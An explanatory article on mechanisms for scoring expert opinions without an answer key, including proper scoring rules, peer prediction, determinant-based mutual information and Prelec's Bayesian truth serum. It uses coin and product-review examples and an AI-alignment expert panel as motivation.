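# Peer Prediction, the Bayesian Truth Serum and the Surprisingly Popular Answer: Expert Judgment Without Ground Truth

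## The problem of scoring opinions without an answer key

Peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule are methods for eliciting information from a group of people without ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of what the respondents say. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have worked on them since the early 2000s. Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum pay each respondent according to how their report relates to other people's reports. The surprisingly popular rule picks the answer that got more votes than the voters predicted, and it does not require payment. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 payment schemes that do not need ground truth and could not yet recommend them for science, policy or business, because there is little evidence that they work and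 most respondents cannot understand them.

Suppose a government asks twenty researchers whether a given alignment method (a technique for making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend) would still work on AI systems far more capable than people. The government wants to reward the researchers who answer correctly, but it can't tell who they are because nobody has such a system to test the method on. Tests on weaker systems are relevant, but the dispute is about whether their results carry over.

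Waiting a few years may not help much either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who disagreed about the danger from AI looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. The median pair of participants differed by 22.7 percentage points on the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. One of the best questions they found was expected to reduce that gap by only about 1.2 points.

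### Why the key is missing

Some questions do get an answer, but too late to reward forecasters for accuracy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A forecaster who will die before the total is known has little reason to work hard on the estimate. The problem is worse when the event itself would prevent payment. Lehmann imagines a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay once the quarter is over. The respondent collects only if the firm survives, so she maximizes her expected payment by reporting zero, whatever she believes. A panelist who thinks an alignment method would fail catastrophically is in much the same position.

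Other questions concern a world that never comes about. A government that imposes a mask mandate does not see how many people would have died without one. Karger and colleagues explain why the difference between two conditional forecasts, deaths with a mandate and deaths without, is not the mandate's effect, even though the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored. A forecaster who thinks that governments impose mandates mainly when an epidemic is already bad will predict more deaths given a mandate, even if she is convinced that mandates save lives. To measure the effect, the organiser has to ask about a mandate that starts immediately while everything else stays the same, and at least one of the forecasts in that comparison can never be checked against an outcome.

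In other cases, only the respondent can observe the truth. Lehmann's examples are the side effects a patient felt during a drug trial and whether she drank alcohol during it. The organiser has only her report to go on.

Some claims may have no observable test. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) mentions the "quality" of a product, which may have no objective outcome to check against. Conceptual disputes are harder examples. Two researchers could agree on everything a system will ever do and still disagree about whether its behaviour amounts to deception, or whether a method that produces such behaviour has "worked".

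The alignment question combines several of these problems. The answer comes late, if at all, and part of the dispute is about what it would mean for a method to work. The panel's verdict can also prevent the test that would check it. Miller and colleagues describe an admissions committee member with an effective veto. If she rates an applicant badly, the applicant is rejected, so her rating necessarily agrees with the outcome. Similarly, if twenty researchers say that a method would fail and the developers then drop it, the question becomes counterfactual and nobody learns whether the researchers were right.

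Some questions that look uncheckable do not belong on this list because, as Lehmann notes, payment against the truth still works when a check is unlikely but possible. An organiser who wants honest opinions on whether ten published studies would replicate can promise to rerun one of them and pay according to the result. Where such a check is available, it is the better tool because the respondent's best report does not depend on what anyone else says.

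### Honest answers and correct answers

An organiser without an answer key has two jobs. The first, elicitation, is getting each respondent to report what he or she actually believes. The second, aggregation, is combining the reports into one answer. A method can do either without the other. A payment rule for individual forecasts may elicit beliefs perfectly but leave the organiser with twenty different numbers. An ordinary poll aggregates answers but gives respondents no reason to be candid. Even so, Goel, Reeves and Pennock (2009) remark in *Collective Revelation* that simple polls do surprisingly well.

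Miller and colleagues give several reasons to pay raters for honest opinions. Forming an opinion takes time and effort, and the benefit goes to somebody else. Raters may also want to be nice, fear retaliation, have a conflict of interest or care how their opinion makes them look. All of these reasons could apply to an alignment researcher judging a method from her own employer.

Elicitation succeeds when respondents answer honestly, and aggregation succeeds when the combined answer is correct. Respondents can be completely honest and still be wrong. Drazen Prelec, the inventor of the Bayesian truth serum, illustrates this in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (2019) with a list of survey questions that he reads in two ways. One asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If the truth is person-dependent, the true answer is whatever the respondent believes, so someone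 who sincerely says yes has told the truth. If it is impersonal, the answer is no, since the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec also cites a survey in which Americans put foreign aid at 29 percent of the federal budget on average, when the correct figure is below 1 percent. Better incentives for honesty would not have corrected that average, because presumably most of the respondents meant what they said.

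Experts' honest opinions can also be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were specialists in the subjects at issue and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record in earlier tournaments. The organisers rewarded accuracy, which gave participants good reason to report their real opinions. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that language models scored significantly higher than participants had expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The superforecasters underestimated the scores by more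 than the specialists did.

### The logarithmic scoring rule

When the outcome will be known, proper scoring rules solve the honesty half of the problem. A proper scoring rule pays for a probability forecast so that the expected payment is highest when the forecast is honest. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this formally. Let S(P, Q) be the score a forecaster expects if she reports the probabilities P and believes Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q, so that any misreport lowers her expected score.

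The logarithmic rule is the one that matters most for the methods to come. It pays

C + ln p(x),

where x is what happened, p(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to it and C is a constant. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the organiser can use C to bring typical payments above zero; C has no effect on which report is best. Take a forecaster who is 90 percent sure that an event will happen, and set C to zero.

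| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at 90% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.44 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.33 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.47 |

Raising her report to 99 percent gains her a tenth of a point in the likely case and loses her 2.3 points in the unlikely one. This lowers her expected score, because she thinks the likely case is only nine times as probable as the other. Lowering her report to 70 percent also reduces her expected score. In general, someone who believes the probability is q and reports p has an expected score of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, and the curve bends downward everywhere, so only the honest report maximizes the expected score.

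Without the logarithm, the payment would reward exaggeration. Suppose the organiser paid a dollar times the probability given to what happened. The 90 percent believer would expect 82 cents from an honest report (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 90 cents from claiming certainty, so she would exaggerate. Other strictly proper rules exist, such as the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between forecast and outcome. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Metaculus uses the logarithmic score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. All such rules encourage honesty on the assumption that the respondent cares only about her expected payment; a person who dislikes risk may shade her report toward the middle.

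All of these formulas contain an x, which stands for the correct answer. The alignment panel has no known answer to use as x, so the organiser cannot compute anyone's payment. The obvious substitute is another panelist's answer.

### A panel with a coin

A toy case shows what that substitution involves. An organiser has two biased coins. One lands heads 85 percent of the time and the other 45 percent. He picks one at random, and each panelist tosses it once, out of sight of the others. The question is which coin it is, and nobody will ever find out. (The numbers come from an example in Miller and colleagues, in which the coins are a good and a bad product and the tosses are customers' experiences.)

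The toss a panelist sees is her signal, the private evidence or impression on which she bases her answer. All panelists know how the coins are biased and start by giving each coin a probability of one half of being in play. This is the common prior assumption, that respondents start with the same probabilities and differ only in their signals. Conditional independence is the assumption that, once the true state is fixed, one respondent's signal gives no further information about another's. If a panelist knew which coin was in play, learning her neighbour's toss would not help her predict another panelist's.

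But she does not know which coin it is, so each toss gives information about the others. Before tossing, she estimates a 65 percent chance that another panelist will see heads. If her own toss is heads, the better coin becomes more likely and her estimate rises to 71 percent. If it is tails, her estimate falls to 54 percent. Every peer prediction payment scheme uses this link between what a person has seen and what she expects others to have seen.

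The coin example assumes a common prior, which is a strong demand to make of a panel of experts. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) points out that under a common prior, two people with the same private information must hold the same belief about the world. Alignment researchers who have read the same papers may not. Goel and colleagues regard independent evidence as by far the most stringent of their own assumptions, and they give an example of how aggregation can fail without it, even when everyone is honest. Three coins lie in a row, and Alice and Bob each look at two of them, so that they have one coin in common. Each truthfully reports one head and one tail, which fits heads, tails, heads and tails, heads, tails equally well. If they had looked at separate coins, the organiser could have added their counts. Here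 he can't combine the reports correctly because he cannot tell how much of the evidence he is counting twice.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest way to use one panelist's answer to score another's is to pay both when they match. In the single-coin example, a panelist who tossed tails thinks it 79 percent likely that the coin is the one that favours tails. But that coin favours tails only slightly, and the other favours heads heavily, so she still thinks there is a 54 percent chance that a randomly chosen colleague tossed heads. If her colleagues are honest, she has a 54 percent chance of earning the reward by reporting heads and a 46 percent chance by reporting tails, so she reports heads. Everyone who tossed heads does the same, and the organiser receives a unanimous report of heads whichever coin he handed out.

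Agreement payments can sometimes reward honesty. According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), when there are two possible signals, honesty is an equilibrium if each respondent, after seeing her own signal, thinks a peer is more likely to have seen the same signal than the other one. If the coins instead land heads 85 and 15 percent of the time, a panelist with tails expects to match an honest peer about 75 percent of the time, so she earns more by reporting tails. Even then, the panelists would earn more by all agreeing to say heads, since they would match every time. The condition fails when someone has evidence for a view that she expects most of her colleagues not to share, and hers is the report the organiser most needs.

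Keynes described this problem in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, long before anyone designed such payments. He compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who must choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the entrant whose choice comes closest to the average preference of all the entrants. It is no use choosing the faces one finds prettiest, or even those that most people find prettiest, because the other entrants are also trying to guess what everyone else will choose. Keynes thought that reputation affects investors in a similar way, since "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Reputation may therefore create the same problem on an expert panel even when nobody offers the experts money.

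A game that Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004 illustrates the loss. They built it to get images labelled cheaply, and it rewards two players if they give the same picture matching labels. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that her partner will. She should type "lynx", because her partner is more likely to type that too. This hardly matters for labelling pictures, since a common word is often good enough. It matters more for a panel of specialists, because the organiser has convened them for knowledge that is not common.

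Karger and colleagues face the same difficulty in their method, reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate group. A forecaster who has read a relevant article in an obscure language should ignore it if she thinks the other group has not seen it. Their remedy is to make the groups large. If each of fifty people in the other group has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all fifty miss it is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about half a percent. That low figure depends on independence. If the fifty read the same languages and follow the same journals, they will tend to find or miss the article together, and the chance that they all miss it could be close to 90 percent.

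The panelist who tossed tails did have information for the organiser, because her toss lowered her estimate of the chance that a colleague had tossed heads from 65 percent to 54. But a payment for matching gives her no reason to reveal that change. Her best choice is still to report heads, since 54 percent is more than half.

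## Peer prediction: paying experts for what their reports reveal about other reports

In 2005 Miller and colleagues published a payment rule, which they named the peer-prediction method, that gives the panelist who tossed tails a reason to say so. The organiser converts her report into a forecast of a colleague's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule, rather than checking whether the two reports match. If she reports tails, he enters a 54 percent chance that the colleague reports heads; if she reports heads, he enters 71 percent. Since she tossed tails, she believes the 54 percent forecast, and only an honest report gets it entered. Under the logarithmic rule, Miller and colleagues calculate that her expected score is −0.69 if she reports tails and −0.75 if she reports heads.

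### From report to forecast to payment

In a second example, reviewers test products, half of which are good and half bad. A reviewer sees "high" quality with probability 0.8 if the product is good and 0.3 if it is bad. The reviewers and the organiser all know these numbers.

The organiser first uses the report to work out how likely the product is to be good. The probability that the product is good and the reviewer sees "high" is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. The probability that it is bad and the reviewer sees "high" is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. After a "high" report, the probability that the product is good is therefore 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. After a "low" report, it is 0.10/0.45, or about 0.22.

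He then turns this into a forecast of what a second reviewer will report. After "high", the chance that the peer also sees "high" is 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3, or about 0.66. After "low", it is about 0.41. Finally, he pays the first reviewer the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual report. If the peer is honest, the first reviewer's expected scores are as follows.

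| She saw | She reports | Forecast that the peer says "high" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0.66 | −0.64 |
| high | low | 0.41 | −0.77 |
| low | low | 0.41 | −0.68 |
| low | high | 0.66 | −0.81 |

Her expected score is 0.66 ln 0.66 + 0.34 ln 0.34 if she reports honestly, and a lower 0.66 ln 0.41 + 0.34 ln 0.59 if she lies, because lying changes the forecast but not her belief about the peer. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that it is each reviewer's best choice if the others are honest. The argument works for any strictly proper scoring rule, provided that different signals lead to different forecasts. Miller and colleagues show that this condition fails only by coincidence. The reviewer doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but she has to trust the organiser to do it properly.

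Multiplying every payment by the same positive number leaves the best report unchanged, so the organiser can scale payments up to reward effort. Suppose that testing the product takes $10 worth of a reviewer's time. If her peers are honest, she averages −0.66 points by testing and reporting honestly, and −0.72 by skipping the test and always saying "high". The gap is about 0.06 points, so a point has to be worth roughly $170 for testing to be worth her time. The organiser can also add 1.09 points to every payment so that no reviewer owes him money. A reviewer who tests and reports honestly then earns about $74 on average.

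Miller and colleagues suggest scaling payments in the same way to outweigh conflicts of interest, but that gets expensive. A reviewer who saw "high" loses only 0.13 points by lying. If the lie is worth $1,000 to her, the organiser has to pay about $7,700 a point, and her payment will then vary by more than $5,000 depending on one peer's report.

### What the organiser has to know

The organiser needed the numbers 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 to make his forecasts. Witkowski and Parkes, in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, say the method's critical requirement is that the respondents share a common prior and the organiser knows it. Suppose one reviewer does not share this prior and thinks that 90 percent of the products are good. After seeing "low", she still thinks there is a 0.66 chance that a peer will see "high". The organiser attaches that same forecast to a report of "high",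 so she reports "high".

Miller and colleagues propose estimating the prior from past ratings, which is reasonable for a website with thousands of rated films, but an expert panel on a new question has no such history. They also suggest asking raters for their priors, preferably before they see the product. Witkowski and Parkes developed a method along these lines in 2011 that needs no common prior, but the organiser must question each person both before and after she gets her signal. They note that this rules out opinion polls because people have already formed their opinions, which is usually true of experts as well.

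A reviewer may also know something about her peers that the organiser doesn't. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who can guess how the computer scientists will rate a proposal. If the organiser asks only for her own view, she may misreport it to bring his forecast of their ratings closer to hers. Miller and colleagues compare her to a subordinate who has an opinion of a project and a good idea of what the boss will think of it. No scoring rule can extract only her opinion of the project.

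### When everyone says "high"

The expected scores in the table assume honest peers. If every reviewer always says "high" without testing anything, each gets ln 0.66, or −0.41, while honest reviewers average −0.66. Nobody gains by switching to "low" alone, since that would score ln 0.41, or −0.89. This is an uninformative equilibrium, and it pays more than the truthful one. At $170 a point, each reviewer earns about $116 for no work, compared with $74 for $10 worth of work. If everyone always says "low", each gets −0.53, which is also better than the honest average.

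Miller and colleagues offer several defences against collusion among raters. The organiser can choose each rater's peer at random after the reports are in. That makes private deals harder, but a rater who expects everyone to say "high" can say it too without knowing who her peer is. The organiser can also make each rater fund another rater's payment, so that the payments sum to zero and the group cannot gain at the organiser's expense. But raters who collude would still save the cost of testing.

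Any payment rule that uses only the reports has an uninformative equilibrium. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain that if nobody else's report depends on what they saw, a reviewer has no reason to let hers depend on what she saw. A designer can at most make these equilibria pay badly. This matters in practice because at least one laboratory group has settled on such an equilibrium.

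### Agreement minus chance agreement

An organiser who asks many questions can avoid paying experts who give the same answer to every one. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced the idea in 2013 for yes-or-no answers. Two reviewers each judge several products, only some of them in common. A reviewer earns 1 if the two agree on a product that both judged. She loses 1 if her report on a product that only she judged agrees with the other reviewer's report on a product that only he judged. She does not know in advance which of her reports the organiser will use for the bonus and which for the penalty.

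| What both reviewers do | Agreement on the same product | Agreement across products | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.63 | 0.505 | 0.125 |
| Always say "high" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The row for honest reporting comes from the product example. Two reviewers of the same product both see "high" 36.5 percent of the time and both see "low" 26.5 percent of the time, so they agree 63 percent of the time. Reports on different products agree by chance 50.5 percent of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). If reports are unrelated to the products, they agree as often on different products as on the same one, so the payment averages zero.

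The subtraction also gives the panelist who got tails a reason to be honest, although she sees only a 46 percent chance that a colleague got tails too. Only 35 percent of tosses come up tails overall, so reporting tails gives her an expected score of 11 points after chance agreement is subtracted. She can gain from honestly reporting a minority view as long as her holding it makes it more likely that a colleague holds it too. The organiser no longer needs to know the prior, since he calculates the chance rate from the reports.

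According to Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule needs only two questions but assumes that honest answers are positively correlated. Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues proposed in 2016, drops that assumption and handles questions with more than two possible answers. It pays for pairs of answers that occur together more often than chance would predict, even if the answers differ. For example, a harsh reviewer's three stars may go with a lenient reviewer's four. The organiser must either know these pairs beforehand or learn them from a large number of questions. If the pairs are learned from a finite number of questions, the guarantee of truthfulness is only approximate.

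All of these rules also require the questions to be alike. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists as a standard assumption that participants cannot distinguish the tasks before they see their signals. A questionnaire violates this assumption if it mixes questions whose answer is obviously yes with questions whose answer is obviously no. Respondents would agree perfectly on each question but only by chance across questions, so they would earn a lot for saying what everyone knows.

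### Mutual information and the determinant

Kong and Schoenebeck generalised the idea by paying each person the mutual information between her reports and a peer's, which measures how much one report helps to predict the other. In the product example, an organiser who ignored the first reviewer would give the second a 0.55 probability of reporting "high" and average −0.688 on the logarithmic score. With the first reviewer's honest reports, he averages −0.656. The improvement, 0.032, is the mutual information. If both reviewers always say "high", he can predict the second report perfectly without the first, so the improvement is zero.

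Honesty pays under this rule because of the data processing inequality. If a reviewer garbles her signal, by adding noise or merging answers, her report cannot become a better guide to her peer's. This holds whether or not the peer is honest. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) defines the resulting guarantee, dominant truthfulness: honesty maximises a person's expected payment whatever the others do, and is strictly better than uninformative reporting if she believes the others are honest. A flat fee meets the first condition but not the second. (Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt a related score to language models.)

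The difficulty is that the organiser has to estimate mutual information from a limited number of answers. Kong replaced the usual measure with one that he can estimate without bias from a few questions. Arrange the probabilities of the four possible pairs of reports in a two-by-two table. The table's determinant is

P(both "high") × P(both "low") − P("high", "low") × P("low", "high").

For honest reviewers in the product example, the determinant is 0.365 × 0.265 − 0.185 × 0.185, or 0.0625. It is zero when the reports are independent. If a reviewer garbles her reports, she multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1, such as 0.8 if she flips one report in ten. Her expected payment is proportional to the square of the determinant, so in that case she loses 36 percent of it.

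For questions that have two possible answers, such as "high" and "low", the organiser takes four questions and splits them into two pairs. A pair scores 0 unless both reviewers answered "high" to one question and "low" to the other. If they did, the pair scores 1 when their answers matched and −1 when they were opposite. The organiser multiplies the two pair scores to get the payment. In general, the mechanism needs twice as many questions as there are possible answers, so five-star ratings require ten questions.

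Kong's mechanism is dominantly truthful, and when everyone is honest, each participant is paid at least as much as under any other combination of strategies. It needs only two participants, and they can hold different priors. The questions must be independent and similar in advance, and each person must turn signals into answers in the same way on every question. The mechanism cannot distinguish an honest reviewer from one who always swaps "high" and "low", because squaring removes the sign.

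The payments are also very noisy. Honest reviewers in the product example earn 1 about 4.2 percent of the time, −1 about 2.6 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1/64. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) derives a less variable payment that does not depend on the order of the questions.

### What the work of 2025 and 2026 changed

For yes-or-no answers, Aznag and colleagues prove that Kong's mechanism is nearly unique. They consider rules that pay zero on average for independent reports and never reward garbling, however the two people's signals are related. With three or fewer questions, every such rule pays zero on average whatever people report. With four or five, the squared determinant is the only possibility, apart from changes of scale. With six, other rules also meet the conditions. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule needs fewer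 questions because it relies on an assumption about how the signals are related.

Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, extends the result to more answers and explains the limit. The probability of any sequence of reports is a product of entries in the probability table, so the expected payment from a fixed number of questions is a polynomial in those entries. Ordinary mutual information is not a polynomial because it contains logarithms. Kong proves that when each person has n possible answers, any polynomial that meets the two requirements needs at least 2n questions. If one person rates on a five-star scale and the other answers yes or no, the person giving the star ratings earns zero on average under every such rule.

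Even with equal answer sets, these rules sometimes pay nothing for real information. Suppose the answers are "yes", "no" and "unsure", and that a reviewer's "unsure" predicts the same distribution of her peer's answers as an even mixture of her "yes" and "no" would. Kong gives a table of this kind in which the two people's answers are clearly related but the determinant is zero. Honest reviewers would earn nothing on average, and no other rule that uses a fixed number of questions and meets the requirements can do better.

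Kong contrasts these bounds with earlier impossibility results, including those of Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), which impose geometric conditions on specified families of distributions. The earlier results assume the organiser knows which family he is dealing with, whereas Kong's bounds apply to a rule that must work for any relation between the signals. Aznag and colleagues get around the limit on rules with a fixed number of questions by letting the number vary at random. Their rule works for any number of answers, strictly penalises garbling that loses information and uses fewer than three questions on average.

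Kong's assumption that people treat every question the same way is also doubtful. A conference reviewer who sees a whole batch of papers may avoid rejecting all of them. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, shows that honesty is still an equilibrium of the determinant mechanism when people can look at all the questions first, but the uninformative equilibrium returns. If two reviewers ignore the products and both report "high, low, high, low", each pair of questions scores 1 and they earn 1 every time. Honest reviewers average only 1/4 in Frongillo's example, where they always see the same thing, and 1/64 in the product example. The organiser could shuffle the questions separately for each reviewer, but the reviewers could still base the pattern on something visible in the questions, such as title length.

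The guarantees also concern only average payments, but people may care about risk too. A reviewer who will lose her job if her score is negative would rather always say "high" and get zero than be honest and risk a −1. Miller and colleagues address risk aversion by paying in lottery tickets, so that the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, look for a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives a person at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy does. They find that no existing mechanism naturally offers this without strong assumptions, and they propose one that does when there are two possible signals. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, gets the same guarantee for rankings by paying people according to how many pairs of items they and a random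 peer put in the same order. The proof covers a broad class of standard statistical models of rankings.

### Opinions finer than the answers

A reviewer's impression of a product is usually more detailed than "high" or "low", and *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* shows that this alone can undo a truthful equilibrium. Suppose each reviewer's impression is the sum of a shared component and a private error, both drawn from a standard bell curve, and the organiser asks reviewers to report "high" if their number is above 0.1. A reviewer at 0.11 should say "high", but she thinks there is only a 48 percent chance that her peer is above 0.1. If she is paid for matching her peer's report, she says "low". Once the reviewers just above 0.1 do this, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, which gives those just above 0.13 the same reason to switch, and this continues until everyone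 says "low".

Subtracting chance agreement stops the slide, but reviewers still don't keep to the organiser's bar of 0.1. About 47 percent of all impressions are above 0.1, so the reviewer's 48 percent is now a reason to say "high". Reviewers slightly below 0.1 have the same reason, and the bar falls to zero. The paper finds that in many cases the payments support only one bar, set by how the impressions are distributed, and reports similar problems for the determinant mechanism. If a panel were asked whether a method "works", the payments would partly determine how much evidence its members required before saying yes.

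Miller and colleagues had already recognised that coarse answers cause problems. They proved that honest reporting in categories is an equilibrium when there are only two types of product, but they had to choose the category boundaries to make this hold. The 2025 paper suggests asking experts for a finer answer, such as low, medium or high, paying for it by correlated agreement, and having the organiser convert it to yes or no.

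### Cheap signals

Gao and colleagues raise a more damaging objection, which applies even if reviewers treat every question alike. Their running example is students grading each other's essays.

1. A student can observe more than one thing about an essay. Judging its quality takes effort, but she can see its length at a glance.
2. Students agree about the cheap signal more closely than about quality. In the extreme case that Gao and colleagues analyse, they agree perfectly and the cheap signal has nothing to do with quality.
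3. The organiser sees only the reports and does not know in advance how careful judgments are distributed.
4. He therefore cannot tell reports about quality from reports about length, and a rule that supports honest reporting of quality may equally support reporting length.

They conclude that for any rule of this kind, there are settings in which some other equilibrium pays everyone more than the careful, honest one.

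Suppose half the essays are long and every student reports "high" for a long essay and "low" for a short one. Their reports always match on the same essay and match half the time on different essays, so the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule pays them 0.5. Honest readers with the accuracy of the product reviewers earn 0.125 and also have to do the reading. The determinant mechanism pays the two groups 1/4 and 1/64. Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for constant reports, but the students who agree most closely still earn the most, whatever they are agreeing about.

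The second premise seems the most open to dispute, because an essay has many visible features and students can coordinate on length only if each expects the others to use it. But the conclusion requires only that some feature stand out. Experts might use the reputation of the laboratory that proposed a method, and those with the same training may rely on the same feature without intending to coordinate.

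### Spot checks and conditioning

In response, Gao and colleagues favour checking some of the reports. A trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grades a random sample of the essays. Students who graded a sampled essay are paid for agreeing with the assistant, and everyone else gets a flat fee. Each student's best choice then no longer depends on what the other students do.

Gao and colleagues prove that using peer prediction for the unchecked essays requires more checking than paying a flat fee for them, for all the applicable mechanisms they know of. In the essay example, suppose the assistant judges as accurately as an honest student, reading an essay costs a student 0.05, and the organiser uses the Dasgupta–Ghosh formula to compare her reports with the assistant's. An honest reader earns 0.125 from a checked essay on average, and a student who reports length earns nothing. If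 the organiser pays a flat fee for the rest, reading pays once he checks 40 percent of the essays. If he uses peer prediction for the rest, students who all report length earn 0.5 on each unchecked essay, and he has to check 85 percent before honest reading pays as well as reporting length.

The assistant doesn't have to know the true grade, only to judge carefully and without bias, so spot checks are possible on some questions that have no answer key. But the students are then paid to predict the assistant's judgment, including any mistakes the assistant shares with careful readers. An organiser who cannot check many essays could use an arrangement proposed by de Alfaro and colleagues in 2015 and described by Gao and colleagues. Trusted graders check only the students at the top of a tree, and peer prediction covers the layers below. Honesty is then the only equilibrium if the incentives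 at the top are strong enough, but every student has to know which layer she is in.

If the organiser knows what the low-effort signal is, he can also condition on it by comparing essays only with others of the same length. Students who report length then agree as often across different essays as they do on the same essay, so they earn zero. Honest readers still earn 0.125, because length is unrelated to quality in this example. But the organiser has to think of the feature before the students do.

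Kong and Schoenebeck offer a version for cases where the organiser has not identified which signals take little effort to get. According to Kong, it also assumes that more sophisticated people know the beliefs of less sophisticated ones. A student who has read an essay also knows how long it is, so she can predict what the skimmers will say, but they can't predict what she will say. The assumption is plausible for essays but less certain for a specialist who has worked on a method for ten years and may no longer remember how it looks at a glance.

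## The Bayesian truth serum

In the peer-prediction method, the organiser has to know the prior to work out what each reviewer expects her colleagues to say. In 2004 Prelec proposed asking the reviewers directly. His Bayesian truth serum asks each respondent for her own answer and for a vote prediction, which is the share of the group she expects to give each possible answer. The organiser then needs to know only the list of possible answers. An answer earns a high score if more people give it than the group predicted.

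This gives the panelist who tossed tails a reason to say so. She expects 46 percent of the panel to report tails, but she knows that colleagues who tossed heads expect only 29 percent to do so. Taking both groups into account, she expects the average prediction for tails to be about 37 percent, so she thinks tails will probably be more common than predicted and heads less common.

The same reasoning applies to opinions. If holding an opinion is evidence that others hold it too, the people who hold it will give the highest estimates of how common it is. Each of them should expect the rest of the group, on average, to underestimate how common it is. This is also true of minority opinions, because the opinion's actual share is compared with the share the group predicted, not with half the votes.

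### The score

A respondent who gives answer k receives

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of the group that gave answer j, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k, and yⱼ is her own prediction for answer j. The organiser can choose any positive number for the weight α.

The first term is the information score. If 10 percent of respondents choose an answer and the group predicted 5 percent, the answer scores log 2, or about 0.69. If the group had predicted 25 percent, the same answer would score log 0.4, or about −0.92.

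The second term, before weighting, is the prediction score. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. It is a version of the logarithmic scoring rule, so a respondent maximises her expected score by reporting her true prediction. In a large group her prediction hardly affects her information score, and her answer hardly affects her prediction score, so she can treat the two questions separately.

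The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the predictions and converts the result back. For predictions of 1, 5 and 25 percent, it is 5 percent, while the ordinary mean is about 10 percent. Low predictions therefore count heavily, and a single prediction of zero makes the geometric mean zero. Witkowski and Parkes point out that a respondent who predicts 0 or 100 percent can also receive an unboundedly negative score, so an organiser would have to rule out or adjust such predictions.

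### A fair coin or a two-headed one

Prelec's 2004 paper illustrates the score with a coin that is either fair or has two heads. Suppose the two are equally likely and each respondent sees one toss. Someone who sees tails knows the coin is fair and predicts that half the group will report tails. Someone who sees heads thinks there is a one-third chance the coin is fair, so she predicts that one-sixth will report tails.

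If everyone is honest and the group is large, the information scores are as follows.

| | Fair coin | Two-headed coin |
|---|---|---|
| Share reporting tails | 50% | 0% |
| Geometric mean of predictions for tails | 29% | 17% |
| Score for answering "tails" | 0.55 | −∞ |
| Score for answering "heads" | −0.26 | 0.18 |

A respondent who saw tails knows that the first column applies, so she earns 0.55 by reporting tails and loses 0.26 by reporting heads. A respondent who saw heads gives the second column a probability of two-thirds. She expects to score only 0.04 by reporting heads, but reporting tails would risk an unlimited loss. Tails is never the majority answer in this example, but it earns the highest score when it occurs.

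### Three results and a sketch of the proof

Prelec proved three things about large groups. The first is that truth-telling is an equilibrium, meaning that each respondent does best by giving honest answers and predictions if everyone else does.

The proof turns a respondent's answer into a forecast, as Miller and colleagues' organiser does.

1. Fix the true state of the world, such as which coin is in play. In a large honest group, the share giving answer k equals the probability that any one person gives it in that state.
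2. Take one colleague. Her prediction for answer k is the probability of k given her own signal.
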